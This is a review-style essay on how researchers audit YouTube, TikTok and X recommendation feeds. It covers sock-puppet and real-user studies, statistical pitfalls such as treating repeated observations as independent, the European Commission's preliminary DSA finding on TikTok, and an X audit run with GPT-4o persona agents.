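From July to December 2020, Chen and colleagues used a browser extension to record which YouTube videos 1,181 Americans opened and which recommendations appeared beside those videos. They used published lists to identify "extremist" channels, such as those of white supremacists, and "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as legitimate but marginalised.

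Only 15% of participants watched any video from an alternative channel, and 6% watched one from an extremist channel. Just 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. People who already subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 84.7% of the views of such channels. About half of the views of both kinds of channel came from links outside YouTube.

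Chen and colleagues then counted rabbit holes by adding one condition at a time:

| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The video came from a more extreme type of channel than the one before | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
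| The person did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

The last row shows a reassuringly small share of visits, but about one person in 33 had such an experience in under six months. Chen and colleagues concede that even very low rates could expose many vulnerable people to harm on a platform as large as YouTube. They treat their figures as a lower bound, partly because the extension did not cover phones. They also point out that some participants may have found these channels through recommendations before 2019 and then subscribed, and the count would miss those earlier recommendations.

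The recommender did show more alternative videos to people who were already watching them. Of the recommendations beside an alternative video, 47.9% led to another one, while such recommendations were very rare beside videos from mainstream news and other channels. Similarly, Haroon and colleagues found that the homepages of puppets with a strongly partisan history mostly showed videos that agreed with it.

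### Changing the recommendations for real viewers

None of these studies measured whether recommendations change what people believe. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, using four experiments with 8,883 participants in total. They built a website that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage.

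In three of the experiments, participants watched up to five videos, choosing each one after the first from four recommendations. The researchers randomly gave some people a balanced set, with two videos on each side of the issue, and others a slanted set, with three videos on the same side as the one just watched and one on the other. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, and participants answered questions about the issue a week before the session and just after it.

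The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Among conservatives, the liberal share of chosen videos was 12 percentage points lower than with balanced recommendations, about what random choice would produce. Among liberals, it was 6 points higher. But opinions barely moved. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), most effects were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, where slanted recommendations moved conservatives by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05.

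The first three experiments were large enough to reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, so they would have detected a large immediate effect. In the fourth, participants watched a fixed sequence of minimum-wage videos instead of choosing their own. The videos either became more extreme or stayed at the same level, and the increase made no detectable difference to participants' opinions.

Liu and colleagues concede that their experiments can't rule out effects from months or years of viewing, effects on a small group of susceptible people, or effects from videos on other topics. They avoided subjects such as white nationalism and vaccine scepticism for ethical reasons. They also kept the supply of videos largely fixed, whereas real creators respond to incentives.

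### How much the results really conflict

Some of the conflict comes from the choice of baseline. In the audit by Haroon and colleagues, the first homepage recommendation was very right 65.5% of the time for puppets with a very-right history and 24.1% of the time for puppets with a centrist history. The very-right puppets' recommendations were therefore far more partisan than the centrist puppets', but they were also milder than the very-right puppets' own training history, which contained only very-right videos. Haroon and colleagues emphasise the comparison with centrist puppets. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' comparison is closer to the one with viewing history, but it sets the recommendations against what a real person went on to watch.

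The studies also define extremity differently. A conspiracy video need not be strongly left or right, so the share of conspiracy channels can rise while average partisanship stays flat. Haroon and colleagues found roughly this pattern. Their lists of problematic channels also include categories such as "Socialist" and "ReligiousConservative", and many viewers would not consider all of those channels harmful. Chen and colleagues found that Joe Rogan's channel alone accounted for 11.8% of visits to alternative videos.

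Studies using test accounts have even reached opposite conclusions about which political side YouTube favours. Haroon and colleagues saw signs of a right-wing bias. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2023) found a left-wing one, using 360 logged-in bots on mobile phones. After watching 30 far-left videos, a bot had to watch an average of 29 far-right ones before its recommendations included more far-right videos than far-left ones. After 30 far-right videos, two far-left ones were enough to reverse the balance. When bots later followed the top homepage recommendation for 30 steps, they tended to move back towards the centre.

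The two audits differed in so many ways that nobody can say which difference reversed the result. One used browsers without logins, and the other used phones with accounts. One mainly followed up-next recommendations, and the other followed the homepage. Haroon and colleagues scored each video by its audience on Twitter, while Ibrahim and colleagues used channel lists that put late-night talk shows on the left.

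Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, varied such choices one at a time, using matched accounts that ran simultaneously. The video an account started its trail from affected the recommendations much more than the 32 videos it had watched in training. This is consistent with how quickly the sidebar dropped far-right videos in the counterfactual-bot experiment. Two audits with identical personas could therefore differ because they started from different videos. Chandio and colleagues concluded that browser cookies are a workable substitute for real accounts, but Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that logged-out browsing behaved differently in their tests.

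The behaviour rule is harder to get right because there is no neutral choice. Some auditors still use the simplest rule, as in *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), where bots with no watch history opened videos in YouTube's French news section during the 2022 presidential campaign and followed autoplay four times. This design can show what YouTube plays for a new user who never chooses what to watch next. Other researchers try to learn the rule from people. *PersonaAct* (2026) describes a model that imitates how real users of short-video apps watch, like, comment and share, and a test that reverses a persona's reactions to see whether the feed changes. Morosini and colleagues let a language model decide, based on a written description of a person. Such rules are more realistic than blind clicking to the extent that they predict what real people do, which auditors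 have to check separately.

The audits with rule-following accounts show what the recommender offers to an account that behaves in a certain way, while the studies by Chen and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues show what happened to particular groups of people. The counterfactual bots fall in between, because they start from real people's histories but then follow artificial rules. A recommender could offer more fringe videos to anyone who clicks blindly and still have little effect on most people, because few of them click that way. All of these findings also describe the recommender at a particular time, and *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that earlier findings about TikTok reproduced poorly.

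### Generated videos without past viewers

For newly generated videos, an auditor has to start with what the recommender offers. The method of Hosseinmardi and colleagues compares a bot's viewing with what a real person went on to watch, and no record of that viewing exists for a clip generated this morning. The auditor could still copy a real person's history and let a bot follow the recommendations into generated content, but could not tell whether the person would have watched more or less of it than the bot did.

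The recommender's choices also matter more on a feed of short videos than they did in the YouTube studies. A person can see a title in YouTube's sidebar and ignore it, so most of the recommendations that Haroon and colleagues counted would never have become views. On a feed such as Vibes, the next clip appears when the user swipes, and the user sees part of it before deciding to leave. The user's preferences still affect later recommendations through how long they watch each clip. If a test account watched every clip to the end, the recommender would register interest in all of them, which is the equivalent of blind clicking.

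The reassuring results also depend on which videos existed when the researchers collected their data. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (Chandio and Nithyanand, 2026) gives some reason to think that supply matters. The study combined a year of YouTube viewing records with surveys taken before and after, and compared 52 people who had become more willing to support illegal or violent political action with 286 whose views had stayed about the same. Channels that were disproportionately popular with the first group used 39.8% more angry language. Over time, changes in what channels produced predicted changes in what people watched more than the reverse, although in the first group, anger in the videos produced and anger in the videos watched each predicted the other. The group of 52 is small, and a pattern over time does not prove a cause. But if supply leads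 demand, a generator that makes niche videos cheap to produce could change what people watch even if the recommender stays the same.

The wrong behaviour rule can also distort the interaction contrast, even if the auditor uses the same rule in every condition. The contrast would not change if the rule added the same amount to all four harm rates, but blind clicking affects ranked feeds most, because clicks there influence what comes next. If it doubled the two ranked rates in the earlier example, from 4 and 15 to 8 and 30, the contrast would rise from 10 to 30 − 3 − 8 + 2 = 21.

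An auditor can test how much the contrast depends on the accounts' viewing behavior by running all four conditions under several viewing rules. One set of accounts might watch everything, another might skip at random, and a third might stay on clips for as long as a sample of real viewers did when shown similar ones. If the contrast is large only for the accounts that watch everything, the auditor has found an effect the system would have on a user who does the same, but would still need to study real viewers to learn how many such users there are.

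## What happened when TikTok audits were repeated

In January and February 2025, Mosnar and colleagues repeated earlier audits of TikTok's "For You" feed, which plays one short video after another, many of them from accounts the user does not follow. Their paper, *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, reports that watching a video for longer had the strongest effect on the feed. In the main earlier audit, which Boeker and Urman had carried out more than three years before, following a creator had the strongest effect, and watching a video for longer had about as much effect as liking it.

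If watch time matters most, a user can end up with a narrow feed of thin bodies and small meals without liking or following anything. But a change in TikTok's recommender may not explain the difference in results, because the videos on the platform had also changed by 2025 and the audit itself differed in several respects.

### Paired accounts on a changed platform

Mosnar and colleagues ran two new accounts at a time, a control and a "personalised" account that differed from it in one respect, such as its location or whether it liked certain videos. In one test, the control played every video once, while the personalised account played videos on topics such as food, games and pets four times. Each account went through 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart. The team ran 17 set-ups, most of them only once. It repeated four with new accounts soon afterwards and reached the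 same conclusions.

Repeating the audits took about nine person-months. The published code for Boeker and Urman's audit lacked essential parts, and the link to the code for a second audit did not work. Boeker and Urman had given some accounts an interest in a sports event that was long over. TikTok had also changed the code of its web pages, and about one item in four was now an advert. TikTok banned five of the test accounts during the audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the team could not run the audit.

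Mosnar and colleagues also corrected a mistake. In some earlier tests, accounts had watched a smaller share of each video on their supposed interests than of other videos, which would give the recommender the opposite signal to the one the auditors intended. This may explain one difference in the results. In the earlier audits, watching more than 75% of a video added little, but in the repeat, the effect was by far the strongest when accounts played a video four times.

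### Likes that TikTok may not have recorded

After the audit, the team requested the test accounts' data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The watch histories almost exactly matched what the accounts had watched, but most accounts' likes and follows were missing. The cause seems to be that the test accounts used TikTok's website. Data from ordinary accounts used only through the website had the same gaps, while likes and follows made in the phone app appeared as expected.

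An account whose likes never reach the recommender is effectively a second control account, so the audit may have compared watching with doing nothing instead of with liking. However, the copy of the data that TikTok sends to users may be incomplete, so a like missing from it could still have reached the recommender.

The gap also casts doubt on one of the audit's more interesting results. In accounts that liked videos on set topics, the share of videos on those topics fell until around the 1,000th video, late in the run, and then rose above the share in accounts that watched such videos for longer. Mosnar and colleagues suggest that after a like, TikTok tries out a wider range of topics before concentrating on the ones the user prefers. If TikTok never registered the likes, the late rise must have some other cause. An auditor could check whether TikTok registers likes by running one account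 for a day and requesting its data before starting the full audit.

### Different measures, different conclusions

Mosnar and colleagues first measured personalisation by popularity. A new account mostly sees hits, and a personalised feed should move on to more obscure videos, so the average number of plays per video should fall further for the personalised account than for its control. They compared the first and last 125 videos:

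| What the personalised account did | Change in plays, control | Change in plays, personalised |
|---|---|---|
| Liked or followed at random | −18% | −67% |
| Liked videos that matched set interests | −66% | −64% |
| Watched random videos for longer | −38% | −2% |
| Watched videos that matched set interests for longer | −64% | −70% |

By this measure, random likes and follows had a large effect, and watching random videos for longer did the opposite of what the team expected. When the accounts had set interests, neither signal made much difference.

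The team then counted two videos as similar if they shared at least one hashtag, and checked whether the control and personalised feeds became less similar. They did so only when the personalised account watched some videos for longer. The difference between the feeds grew by 2.1 percentage points when those videos were random and by 1.4 when they were on set interests. With random likes, the feeds became 9 points more similar. The conclusion that watching is the strongest signal depends on this second measure, and the differences are small for an audit with only one or two pairs of accounts per set-up.

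An audit's result also depends on how it calculates similarity from hashtags. If two videos have ten different hashtags between them and share two, a strict measure gives a similarity of 2 ÷ 10, or 20%, while a looser one counts them as fully similar. Mosnar and colleagues used both to compare accounts in the United States with accounts elsewhere. By the strict measure, the American feeds were about ten times as similar to one another as to most of the foreign feeds. By the looser measure, they were 80% to 90% similar to one another and still about 65% similar to most of the foreign feeds. An auditor could therefore accurately report that location has a very large effect on the feed or only a moderate one, depending on the measure.

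### How soon the feed adapts

Audits also differ in how long they run. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025), Baumann, Arora and colleagues measured how many videos TikTok needs to detect a user's interest. They set 12 bots to engage with gaming videos, 12 with food videos and 12 with both. A language model classified each video as a match or not from its description and hashtags. If the video matched the bot's assigned interest, the bot watched it again, liked it and followed its creator.

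A statistical test located the point at which matching videos became more frequent, which came on average after 66 videos for gaming, 140 for food and 93 for both. Over the whole run, 67% of the videos shown to the gaming bots were about gaming, and 52% of those shown to the food bots were about food. To show that this was amplification, Baumann and colleagues compared the totals with two baselines. The totals were well above both the rate of matching videos before the change and the rate that bots with the other interest received.

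The bots with two interests responded to food and gaming in the same way, but a model the researchers fitted to their feeds settled at 49% gaming and 18% food. The recommender therefore amplified one interest much more than the other, and an auditor who tested only one topic could not generalise the result to other topics.

In the same kind of model, the chance that a gaming bot's next video was about gaming was 68.4% after a gaming video and 67% after any other. Once TikTok had picked up the interest, it kept supplying gaming videos at a steady, high rate, and a single video on another subject barely lowered that rate. This describes the pattern more precisely than the phrase "rabbit hole" does. The feeds also became less varied, with fewer new hashtags appearing as amplification rose.

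Session length can therefore decide the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that food videos make up 10% of the first 140 videos and 60% of all later ones. A session of 150 videos would contain 20 food videos, or 13%. A session of 1,000 would contain 530, or 53%. Two auditors could report these figures for the same recommender and account. Short sessions would also tend to hide a harm of the combination, because the ranked feed would have had little time to diverge from the baseline feed.

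Published figures for TikTok vary almost as widely. Mosnar and colleagues found that about 36% of the videos shown to their accounts matched the set interests. This fits an earlier audit's range of 30% to 50% but is well below what Baumann and colleagues found. That study's bots sent three strong signals at once, and it used a language model instead of a list of hashtags to identify topics. Nobody can tell from these numbers whether TikTok personalised its feed more in one study than in another.

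### Cooking videos on an account that wanted politics

In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026), several members of the same Slovak team later ran 68 accounts for up to 16 days. The accounts posed as Americans aged 18 to 24, and most took one side on flat-earth theory, vaccination, climate change or US politics. Each account first searched for its topic and watched 25 videos that matched its views. After a day's pause, it scrolled through the For You feed for up to about an hour a day. A language model classified each video, and the account watched to the end, liked and bookmarked those that matched its topic and views.

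The accounts did the same with cooking videos, which served as a neutral comparison. Thirty-two of them had never searched for cooking, and over 15 days these accounts received very different numbers of videos on the topics they had searched for:

| Topic | Videos on the topic, for eight accounts together |
|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat-earth theory | 735 |
| Vaccination | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

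Cooking videos took over the feeds of accounts interested in vaccination and climate change, and after about five days they also took over the feeds of accounts interested in flat-earth theory. In the feeds of accounts interested in politics, cooking made up about a quarter of the videos but never overtook politics. In a second group of 32 accounts that had searched for both cooking and a contested topic, cooking dominated almost from the start.

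Pecher and colleagues think this suggests that TikTok steers users away from topics with a lot of misinformation. They argue that popularity can't be the whole explanation, because vaccine and US politics hashtags are about equally common. However, the behaviour rule may have contributed. An account liked every cooking video it saw, but had few chances to show interest in vaccine videos if it rarely saw them. A small initial difference in supply could have grown with each session. Running a few accounts that skipped cooking videos would have tested this.

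If the accounts saw six climate videos because few suitable ones were available, people could use a generator to make more, and the next audit might find hundreds. If TikTok limits how often it shows climate videos, making more would have less effect.

Most accounts with political views received videos from their own side. Four other accounts watched videos from both sides equally in January 2026, but received far more left-leaning videos than right-leaning ones. Some audits around the 2024 US election had found a tilt to the right. Pecher and colleagues say their result may partly reflect events in the United States at the time of their audit.

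They also report a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻²² for the tilt, meaning that chance alone would almost never produce a difference this large. The tilt may be real, but four accounts can't support that claim. If each account were equally likely to lean left or right, all four would lean the same way one time in eight. A p-value as small as theirs is only possible if the test treats many observations from the same account as independent.

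### Half a million observations from 67 accounts

Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, show how misleading this mistake can be. They examined the claim that TikTok "shadow bans" one side of a political dispute, meaning that it quietly shows that side's videos to fewer people. They chose 67 political accounts, assigned each to a side, and recorded the public counts on 2,753 of the accounts' videos every hour for most of April 2026, producing 556,946 observations. They measured reach as plays per 1,000 followers.

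Treating every hourly observation as independent gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁴⁰ for the difference in reach between pro-Israel and pro-Palestine accounts. When each account was reduced to a single value, the p-value was 0.81. An account from one side had greater reach than an account from the other in about 53% of pairings, which is close to an even split. The result for videos about Donald Trump was similar.

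The hourly data contain much less information than their number suggests, because a video's count at three o'clock is almost the same as its count at two. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if observations from the same source are no more alike than any others and 1 if they are identical. A standard formula then gives the number of independent observations that the data are worth:

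effective number = observations ÷ (1 + (observations per source − 1) × correlation)

The three political topics had 173,050 hourly observations of 940 videos, or about 184 per video. Observations of the same video had a correlation of 0.98, so the total must be divided by about 180, which leaves the equivalent of about 960 independent observations. For comparing the two sides, the effective number is even smaller, because the videos came from only a few dozen accounts.

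Ibrahim and Girmay then randomly assigned the accounts to sides 3,000 times, which removed any real effect of political stance. A sound test should still find a "significant" difference in about 5% of these assignments. The test on accounts found one in 4%, and the test on hourly observations found one in 95%. An auditor using the hourly test would therefore almost always report a shadow ban, even when none existed.

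The study's own negative result could only rule out large differences, because it covered just 25 accounts on Israel and Palestine and 31 on Trump. The results are still compatible with one side having greater reach in nearly 75% of pairings. The study also used hand-picked accounts, and plays per follower depend partly on how an audience behaves. It therefore does not show that TikTok treats both sides equally.

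The formula applies to sock puppets too. Suppose ten accounts each watch 1,000 videos, and the correlation between videos on the same account is only 0.05. The 10,000 observations are worth about 196 independent ones. Doubling the number of videos per account raises that to only 198, while doubling the number of accounts raises it to 393. Once sessions are long enough for the feed to adapt, any remaining money is better spent on more accounts.

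### The European Commission's finding on rabbit holes

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, which can do harm when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission concluded that TikTok had neither properly assessed this "rabbit hole effect" nor done enough to prevent it.

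According to the press release, which Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes at length, the Commission found that pressing TikTok's "not interested" button may not change the feed enough, because TikTok gives more weight to viewing time than to a user's choice to see less of something. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users say they want, stop using viewing time to choose videos, and test the recommender regularly.

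TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed*, 2026). The company also said that the Commission had misrepresented how the platform works, and that users have direct control over what they see. TikTok can inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Such proceedings have no fixed deadline (Ströbele Romero, *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich*, 2026).

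*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) gives the fullest account of the evidence. Officials obtained internal documents and data from TikTok, and psychologists, psychiatrists and system-design specialists helped them examine roughly 20,000 videos. The officials chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, because they were studying harm from repetition. They concluded that TikTok's method of varying the feed, which it calls dispersion, does not work, and that refreshing the feed helps only briefly. One official said they had not needed to see the exact algorithm.

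TikTok's risk report for 2025 offers little evidence to the contrary. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) explains that dispersion is meant to break up runs of similar videos that TikTok permits, but that TikTok never states in the report how much repetition it will tolerate. To justify rating the remaining risk as "medium", TikTok cites its removals of videos that break its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Those numbers can't show whether dispersion works, because dispersion applies to videos that TikTok leaves up.

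TikTok may have much better evidence. Martin mentions an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg, according to which the company kept about 10% of its users as a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure. If TikTok chose those users at random, comparing them with everyone else would show how much the changes reduced repetition for real people.

The outside audits by Mosnar, Baumann, Pecher and their colleagues tested interests such as pets, gaming and politics. Unlike them, the Commission asked clinicians whether a sequence of videos could harm someone, and it tested whether users can get out of a narrow feed. Its claim about viewing time agrees with what Mosnar and colleagues found, and does not depend on likes made on a website that may not record them.

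But outsiders can't check the work, because officials are keeping their test methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them. Public descriptions of the tests don't give the number of test accounts, the length of the sessions or the baseline. A figure of 20,000 videos could come from 20 accounts or 2,000, and 20 accounts would be much weaker evidence about TikTok's users as a whole. TikTok will see the file, so it can challenge the methods even if other researchers can't.

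If TikTok stops using viewing time in Europe, auditors could measure the effect by running the same accounts before and after the change, alongside a matching set in a country where the feed stays the same. They would have to start before the change, because nobody outside the company can recreate the old feed afterwards.

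## An audit of X with 1,120 accounts run by AI agents

The TikTok test accounts followed scripts, so an account could like every cooking video it saw for two weeks, when a real person might lose interest. Morosini and colleagues replaced the script with a language model that predicts how a particular person would react to each post. They planned 1,120 such accounts for X and ran the audit from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November. They recorded more than 200,000 appearances of posts in the accounts' feeds. They wanted to know how X responds to a user's age, gender and location when the rule for the user's behaviour stays the same, and how X's ranked feed differs from a chronological one.

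### Fourteen personas and one model

The team built 14 personas. It drew gender, race, city and education from US census figures, and weighted ages by how many people of each age use X. It gave each persona one of nine political types that the Pew Research Center derived from surveys of Americans' values. Eight personas were on the left and six on the right. One persona was a white Hispanic man in his thirties or forties who lived in Nevada, had finished high school and belonged to the "Faith and Flag Conservatives", a highly religious group.

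A fixed prompt described the persona to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. For each post, the model received the text, the author and the numbers of likes, reposts and replies. It repeated the post, explained its reaction and chose whether to like the post, follow the author, read the replies or ignore the post. Before the audit, the model chose accounts to follow from X's suggestions. Each account was meant to browse eight times a day, for about ten minutes each time. Half of the sessions used the "For You" feed, which X ranks, and half used the "Following" feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first.

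Each persona had 80 planned accounts in four groups of 20. In the baseline group, the profile matched the prompt. Each of the other groups differed in one thing that X could see or infer: the state the account connected from, the declared birth date, or the gender that the display name suggested. For the Nevada man, the alternatives were Texas, an age of 65 or over, and a woman's name. The prompt still described the same man in Nevada, so GPT-4o kept reacting as him.

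Only 826 of the 1,120 accounts ran, because the others failed verification at sign-up. This left about 15 accounts in each group instead of 20. The median account was active for 12 days.

### What the comparison estimates

Morosini and colleagues define the effect of a visible trait as

Δ = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

Y is a summary of an account's feed, such as the share of toxic posts. S is a signal that X receives, such as a declared age, and s₀ and s₁ are two values of it, say 35 and 70. π is the behaviour rule, here GPT-4o with one persona's prompt. E is the average over many accounts. Δ is how much the average feed changes when X receives a different age, for accounts that react to posts by the same rule.

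Because π is the same in both terms, differences in behaviour rules can't explain Δ. The counterfactual bots on YouTube copied people whose tastes may have been shaped by earlier recommendations. This design avoids that weakness because each agent's politics are set in its prompt before X shows it anything.

The agents' actions can differ even though the rule stays the same. If X showed more posts about pensions to accounts with an earlier birth date, the agents would react to those posts and X would respond to the reactions. Δ includes all of these effects.

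For this comparison, Morosini and colleagues set Y to the "algorithmic lift", the share of a given kind of post on For You minus its share on Following. In an invented example, political posts make up 44% of For You and 40% of Following for the baseline accounts, and 47% and 40% for accounts with an earlier birth date. The lifts are 4 and 7 percentage points, so Δ is 3 points.

### The amplification ratio

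To compare the two feeds themselves, the team used a ratio adapted from *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), Twitter's own experiment, which kept nearly two million daily active accounts on a chronological feed:

amplification = (average share on For You ÷ average share on Following − 1) × 100%

Suppose one account sees 6 toxic posts per 100 on For You and 4 per 100 on Following, and another sees 2 per 100 on both. The average is 4% on For You and 3% on Following, so the amplification is 4 ÷ 3 − 1, or 33%. Each person in Twitter's experiment had only one of the feeds, but every account in this audit used both, so differences between accounts could not distort the comparison.

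A classifier flagged toxic posts. A language model labelled posts that were political, left- or right-leaning, or polarising. A post was polarising if it set social groups against each other in a moral conflict. The team also counted posts by high-reach authors, who had more followers than the median author in the sample.

| Kind of post | Share of Following | Amplification, all accounts | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
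|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| By high-reach authors | 64.5% | +3.4%* | −11.0% | +38.4% |

\* The 95% confidence interval includes zero.

Right-leaning posts were more common on For You than on Following, by about the same proportion for both groups of personas. Left-leaning posts were not more common on For You, even for left-leaning personas, so X was not simply giving accounts more of what they agreed with. The widest gap was in toxic posts, which were 80% more common on For You than on Following for left-leaning personas, with no detectable difference for right-leaning ones.

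Toxic posts have the highest overall ratio but increased less in absolute terms than political posts. They rose from 3.9% of posts to about 5.4%, while political posts rose from 38% to about 43%. The team calculated the confidence intervals by resampling personas, and intervals based on eight or six groups tend to be too narrow, so the 80% figure is probably less certain than its interval of 50% to 110% suggests.

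### Small average effects of age, gender and location

Averaged over all personas, the visible traits made little difference. The team tested three traits on six kinds of post and found two effects that were significant at the 5% level. An older birth date raised the lift for toxic posts by 0.8 percentage points, and a more urban location lowered the lift for polarising posts by 1.6 points. Neither effect remained significant after correcting for the 18 tests. Gender had no significant effect on any kind of post, but the data could not rule out moderate effects. For political posts, the interval for the effect of a male name runs from −1.45 to +3.25 points.

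An average near zero can hide effects that cancel out. If an older birth date raised the toxic share by 2 points for one persona and lowered it by 2 for another, the average would be zero. When the team estimated each persona separately, 26 of 252 effects were significant at the 5% level, about twice the 13 or so expected by chance. For every kind of post, joint tests rejected the hypothesis that all the effects were zero. Seven effects were significant for left-leaning posts, some positive and some negative.

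Morosini and colleagues conclude that X's response to a trait depends on the persona, and that audits that report only averages could miss discrimination against a subgroup. They call the analysis exploratory, which seems right because each estimate compares two groups of about 15 accounts, and standard errors calculated from so few accounts are often too small. Repeating the audit with fewer personas and more accounts for each would test the claim better.

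### Two feeds with different posts

The For You and Following timelines differ in which posts they can contain and how they order them. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) separates the algorithmic For You timeline into posts from followed accounts, which X reorders and filters, and recommendations from accounts the user does not follow. The amplification ratio combines both kinds of post.

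Suppose 10% of the posts from followed accounts lean right, and 20% of the posts X recommends from other accounts do. If For You takes half of its posts from each source at random, 15% of them will lean right, which is an amplification of 50% without any ranking by engagement. An auditor could separate the effects by comparing the followed accounts' posts on For You with the same accounts' posts on Following, and counting the recommended posts separately. Morosini and colleagues acknowledge that their ratio measures the full effect of switching feeds, not the effect of ranking alone.

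The problem is more serious for generated content. If most AI-made posts come from accounts that the user does not follow, switching from Following to For You changes both the supply of generated posts and the ranking. The interaction contrast requires an auditor to change one at a time, so a Following feed would be a poor baseline.

The baseline also depended on GPT-4o, which chose the accounts to follow from X's suggestions. Together, the agents followed only 13 more accounts during the audit, so the Following feeds barely changed. Different initial choices could have changed the ratios even if X had ranked everything the same way.

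Using both feeds could also have affected the results, because a reaction on one feed may influence the other. This would tend to make the feeds more alike and reduce the amplification, so the team checked whether amplification declined over time. For polarising posts, it was 48% on the first day, 33% over the first week and 32% over the full period. The team takes the levelling-off as evidence against continuing spillover between the feeds. But spillover within the first few days would produce the same pattern, and the longer periods include the earlier days, which makes a late decline harder to see.

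### How the agents behaved

The prompt required agents to like a post, follow an account or read replies at least once every five posts, so that X would have engagement data to learn from. GPT-4o judged each post in a separate call, with no memory of its earlier actions, so it could not tell when five posts had passed. It acted on about 63% of posts, far above the 20% minimum. It read the replies to 57% of posts and liked 5.8%.

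The agents liked posts at close to the human rate. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recorded likes on roughly 4% to 5% of posts in an experiment with real X users, reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). But few people would open the replies to more than half of the posts they see. Other researchers have also had to restrain simulated users. The prompts in *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) include a reminder that people typically take very few actions.

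Reading replies is also an ambiguous signal. The prompt offered this option to agents who were curious about what other people thought, and an agent with a progressive persona might read the replies to an infuriating post for that reason. If X treats opening a thread as interest, it may show the agent more infuriating posts. This could explain part of the 80% figure for toxic posts, although the published results do not break down the agents' actions by type of post.

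The time an agent spent on a post did not reflect its interest either, because GPT-4o had to process each post before the agent could ignore it. This may matter little on X if the ranking relies mainly on likes and replies. On a feed of short videos, where watch time can be the strongest signal, the recommender would record long watch times on every video, regardless of the agent's persona. An auditor of such a feed would have to make the agent decide how long to watch.

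### How well language models imitate people

One model played all 14 personas, so its habits could affect every account. *LLMs are Introvert* (2025) compared simulated users with real ones in three online events. The agents matched real users' stances with an F1 score of 0.63 and their emotions with a score of 0.61, where 1 is a perfect match. The simulated users also became less diverse over time than the real ones. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that simulated discussions often drift towards consensus where real ones stay divided, and that models flatten the differences within identity groups. The 80 accounts for each persona shared one prompt, which makes them even more uniform, while real members of a Pew category differ in what they find funny, offensive or dull.

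*Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026) cautions that simulated engagement could change with the model family, the wording of the prompt and the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. Morosini and colleagues used one combination of these, so nobody knows whether agents running on another company's model would have ended up with the same feeds.

Some evidence suggests that agents can predict the direction of an effect. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) showed 13,835 agents simulated feeds of 40 real posts. In some feeds, they replaced two or four posts with news. As a result, the agents engaged more with news, as people had in an earlier field experiment. The effect was also similar in size, relative to the amount of news added.

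Their result on post position is harder to trust. News received 8% of the agents' actions when two news posts were placed at random positions, and 41% when the same posts were in first and third place. People also pay more attention to the top of a feed, but the human experiment did not test position, and some of this jump may come from how a language model reads a long list. The agents on X saw one post at a time, so this bias could not affect them.

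### Where the bias cancels and where it doesn't

Morosini and colleagues reply that their method does not require an accurate imitation of people, only that every copy of a persona follow the same rule and behave realistically enough for X to personalise the feed. A constant error then cancels when they subtract one group's results from another's.

Suppose a real person's lift for political posts would be 4 points with a younger birth date and 6 with an older one, and GPT-4o's habits add 3 points to both. The audit would measure 7 and 9, and the difference of 2 would still be correct. The team claims this only for errors that add the same amount to both groups. If the agents' constant reading of replies doubled the lifts to 8 and 12, the measured difference would be 4, twice the true difference.

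The subtraction cannot correct errors in the level of exposure. In the example with a constant error, the audit would report a lift of 7 points for someone whose real lift was 4. The amplification ratios are also levels, and Morosini and colleagues accept that the model's biases may have affected them.

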